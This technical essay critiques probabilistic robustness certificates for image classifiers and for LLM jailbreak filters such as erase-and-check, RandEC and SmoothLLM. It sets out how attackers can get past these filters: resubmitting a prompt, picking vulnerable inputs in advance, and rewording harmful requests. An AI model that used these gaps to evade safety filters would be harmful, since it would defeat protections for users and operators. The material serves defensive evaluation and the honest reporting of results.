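| Method | Guarantee | Images approved | Approved with the correct label | Model calls per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | High-probability, for each image | 70.06% | 56.08% | 2,000 |
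| ProxC alone | Marginal, 5% limit | 56.11% | 48.53% | 51 |
| ProxC, with smoothing as a fallback | Marginal, 5% limit | 72.35% | not reported | 829 |
| LipNeXt-2B | Deterministic, for each image | not reported | 41.2% | 1 |

Used on its own, ProxC needs about one thirty-ninth as many model calls as randomized smoothing but approves 14 percentage points fewer images. ProxC approved 56.11% of the images, and smoothing had not certified about one in 25 of those (2.29 percentage points). No proof rules out an attacker changing the model's predictions on these uncertified images, though such an attack may not be possible on all of them.

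The fallback version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. It approves 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% for smoothing, but the extra 2.29 points are images that smoothing did not certify, so they don't show greater robustness. The reported average of 829 calls is also a little low for these figures. If the proxy rejects 43.89% of images, the average should be about 907. An average of 829 corresponds to a rejection rate of 39.9%, which may come from a different run.

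Ordinary smoothing can also use fewer copies at this small radius. Suppose it uses 50 copies to choose the label and 100 more to certify it. With the usual 0.1% chance of error, 77 matching votes out of 100 are enough to certify a radius of 0.14. The full procedure certifies 54.65% of test images at the larger radius of 0.5, and nearly all of those images would get at least 77 votes. Smoothing with 150 copies should therefore certify at least 53% of test images at a radius of 0.14, with a guarantee for each one.

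Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude that using fewer copies isn't enough to reduce smoothing's computation to an acceptable level, but their results suggest that it comes fairly close here. ProxC still needs a third as much computation. The case for the fallback version is weaker, since it uses more than five times as many calls as this reduced version of smoothing. Confidence sequences, which let smoothing stop early without losing its guarantee, could also reduce the computation, and they note that designers can combine these sequences with ProxC.

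ProxC loses more at larger radii. At radius 0.5 it approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for full smoothing. At 0.75 it approved none, because the limit for clean images falls to about 0.08%. With fewer than about 1,200 calibration images, adding one to the count is enough to exceed that limit, and the experiments used 200 to 500.

More computation during calibration can help. With a larger network, 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image raised the approval rate at radius 0.5 from about 38% to 50%, without adding computation per query. Zargarbashi and colleagues chose the threshold with one set of noisy copies and checked it with a fresh set, so a lucky draw couldn't influence both steps.

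### What an average limit can hide

The 5% limit applies to all images, including those the proxy rejects, so the share of approvals without a certificate can be much higher, especially when the proxy approves few inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested ProxC on a news article classifier, with attackers who may insert tokens. For one inserted token, ProxC approved 70.7% of articles, and the measured risk was 4.5% of all articles. For five, it approved 4.5%, and the risk was 3.3%. Both risks are within the 5% limit, but if the risk counts approvals without a certificate, as it does for images, nearly three quarters of the approvals in the second case had no proof behind them.

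Errors can also concentrate in certain classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, smoothing had not certified about 6% of all approved images, but the share was 12% for cats and 4% for ships. A designer can calibrate each class separately, but this takes more data.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator normally has just one. Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random calibration sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each. At radius zero, where the limit for clean images is the full 5%, the error rate averaged 5.00% with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. Roughly half of the sets must therefore have exceeded 5%, usually by a small amount. With 5,000 calibration images, the standard deviation fell to 0.45 points.

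Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further because the proxy draws new noise for each query. The 5% limit covers one submission, so an attacker with three attempts could get a false approval on up to 15% of images. ProxC-A uses even less compute, making one model call for both the label and the approval. Its label is also random and can change between queries even without an attack.

### Attackers who choose the input

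ProxC's guarantee covers an attacker who alters an image someone else supplied. If the attacker also chooses the clean image, that image no longer comes from the distribution on which the 5% limit depends. Zargarbashi and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker does not control the data distribution.

An attacker can test inputs in advance and submit only the vulnerable ones, as with the attack strings that survive SmoothLLM's noise. Every attack could then succeed, even though the 5% limit would still hold for inputs from the original distribution.

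People who send harmful prompts to a chatbot decide what to ask and how to word it, and can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. A calibration set of past harmful prompts can't represent what they will try next. A marginal guarantee would be a poor replacement for erase-and-check's certificate, which holds separately for each request that the filter flags. But the 92% certified accuracy with Llama 2 is also only an average over the AdvBench requests, and an attacker can still look for requests that the filter misses.

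Even with images, attackers often have some choice, as when a person who puts stickers on road signs picks the sign. ProxC is better suited to the uses Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding which inputs to send to the full certificate. They say that such uses must be able to tolerate a limited number of errors.

### Other guarantees from random samples

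*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses random inputs to bound how often, across all inputs, a classifier gives a confident answer that a small change would overturn. For each sampled input, the method records the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. If a sample of about 6,800 contains no input with both high confidence and a short distance, the paper's formula gives 99% confidence that such inputs make up less than 1% of all inputs. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network or the images.

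Blohm and colleagues let the user measure the distance with either a verifier or an attack. An attack may miss a closer input that also changes the answer, so the measured distance can be too large. The guarantee then covers only how well that attack will do on new inputs, not how well a better one would.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue et al., 2025) applies sampling to explanations of a classifier's decisions. An explanation here is a set of image regions that produces the classifier's answer when the other regions are hidden. It has "hard stability" if revealing up to r more regions never changes the answer. There are usually too many combinations of added regions to check them all, so the method tests random ones. If 459 random combinations all leave the answer unchanged, we can be 99% confident that at most 1% of all combinations would change it.

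An attacker needs only one combination that changes the answer. With 100 hidden regions and up to three additions, there are 166,751 combinations, so a 1% failure rate would mean that more than 1,600 of them change the answer. Jin, Xue and colleagues state the probabilities correctly but title the theorem "Certifying Hard Stability", although hard stability would require that no combination changes the answer.

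RandEC can turn sampling into a worst-case guarantee because the defender makes the random choice. The stability test gives no such guarantee because it draws at random what an attacker would choose deliberately. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* has the same limitation, since its guarantee concerns random changes to random inputs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also draws inputs and changes at random, then uses a linear model fitted to some of the inputs to predict the risk for the rest.

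A certificate based on sampling can still cover the attacker's worst choice. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who alter training data. Its certificate covers the worst alteration within a limit, but is only probably correct because it is established from sampled scenarios.

### How to report a weakened guarantee

Designers should name the kind of claim next to the number. Cohen and colleagues, for example, report "approximate certified test set accuracy" because the figure rests on sampled votes. They also explain how to turn it into a bound that holds with high probability for the whole test set, and show that this bound differs negligibly from the approximate figure when the error probability is small. When they compare smoothing with a deterministic method, they note in the caption that the two guarantees differ. Zargarbashi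 and colleagues label each result in their main table as pointwise or marginal.

A variant shouldn't be called "certified" just because the procedure it imitates is. Kumar and colleagues mostly follow this rule by calling RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC "empirical defenses". But they also describe the variants' detection rates as "slightly lower in comparison" with the full procedure. This treats a test result and a proved minimum as the same kind of number. Zargarbashi and colleagues use "certified ratio" for both smoothing and ProxC. "Approval rate" would be a safer name for ProxC's figure, since it includes images that no certificate covers.

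Certified and empirical results also need separate columns, because certified results are lower bounds on robustness and empirical results are upper bounds. Chen and colleagues label their attack results as upper bounds and report certified radii elsewhere. The next table separates the two kinds of result for erase-and-check and its variants against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, assuming that DistilBERT flags every harmful request that has no suffix.

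| Procedure | Proved minimum detection rate | Detected in the GCG test |
|---|---|---|
| Full erase-and-check | 100% | not needed for the proof |
| RandEC, six of 20 remainders | 30% per submission | more than 90% |
| GreedyEC, nine iterations | none for two or more added tokens | more than 94% |
| GradEC, 100 iterations | none | 76% |

The proved minimums favor RandEC, but GreedyEC looks slightly better in the last column, so a reader needs both columns to choose between them.

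Designers should report a probability together with its conditions. For a randomized defense, these include the number of samples, the chance of error, whether the defense draws new samples for each query and how many attempts an attacker may make. For a marginal guarantee, they include where the calibration data came from and whether attackers can choose their own inputs. For a conditional guarantee, the assumption should appear in the same sentence as the result. For example, "SmoothLLM stops 99% of attacks that fail after eight character changes" should not be shortened to "SmoothLLM stops 99% of attacks", which is a much broader claim.

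Finally, designers should test the exact procedure they deploy, since even a small approximation in the code can matter. Tobler et al. point out that many certifiers for networks with a Lipschitz bound rely on power iteration, which doesn't guarantee soundness. Power iteration repeatedly refines an estimate of how much a layer can stretch its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can make the Lipschitz bound too small and the certified radius too large.

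The test should include an adaptive attack with a stated budget, because an attack that fails after 100 steps might succeed after 100,000. Chen and colleagues report the number of search steps, the candidates per step and the result of each of three runs. They also define success, which in their main test depends on whether the response contains typical refusal phrases. Such tests are the only evidence for a defense without a proof, but ProxC has a proof and depends on them much less. Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 with a method designed for randomized smoothing, and the average false-approval rate stayed below 1% at every radius above zero. The attack didn't aim to fool the proxy, but the proof covers attacks that do, so the test mainly checks for mistakes in the method or code.

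### RandEC's result, rewritten

Kumar and colleagues summarize RandEC by saying that it detects more than 90% of adversarial harmful prompts while checking only 30% of the erased versions, in 0.03 seconds. A fuller statement could read:

The certificate for erase-and-check does not cover RandEC, its heuristic variant, but a weaker guarantee can be proved. For each submission, RandEC runs a DistilBERT filter on the full prompt and on six versions chosen at random from 20, each with between one and 20 tokens erased from the end. If the filter flags a harmful request, RandEC rejects the same request with any suffix of one to 20 tokens at least 30% of the time. This guarantee applies to a single submission, and an attacker who can submit the prompt three times may have up to a 97.3% chance of getting through. It does not cover rephrased requests, tokens added elsewhere in the prompt or requests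 that the filter misses. In tests, RandEC detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but the attack targeted the filter alone and did not take the erasing into account. No adaptive attack on RandEC has been tried. RandEC runs the filter at most seven times and takes less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. Full erase-and-check runs it at most 21 times and rejects any request that the filter flags, even with a suffix of up to 20 tokens.

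The paper doesn't give the number of attacked prompts in this test, although it was probably the 120 requests held back from training. It also reports only that GCG ran for a "finite number of iterations", so readers can't judge how strong the attack was.

An abstract can state the most important parts of this in one sentence: "RandEC detected more than 90% of GCG suffixes that were not designed to evade it, but if the filter flags every request without a suffix, RandEC's proved minimum is 30% per attempt, compared with 100% for full erase-and-check."
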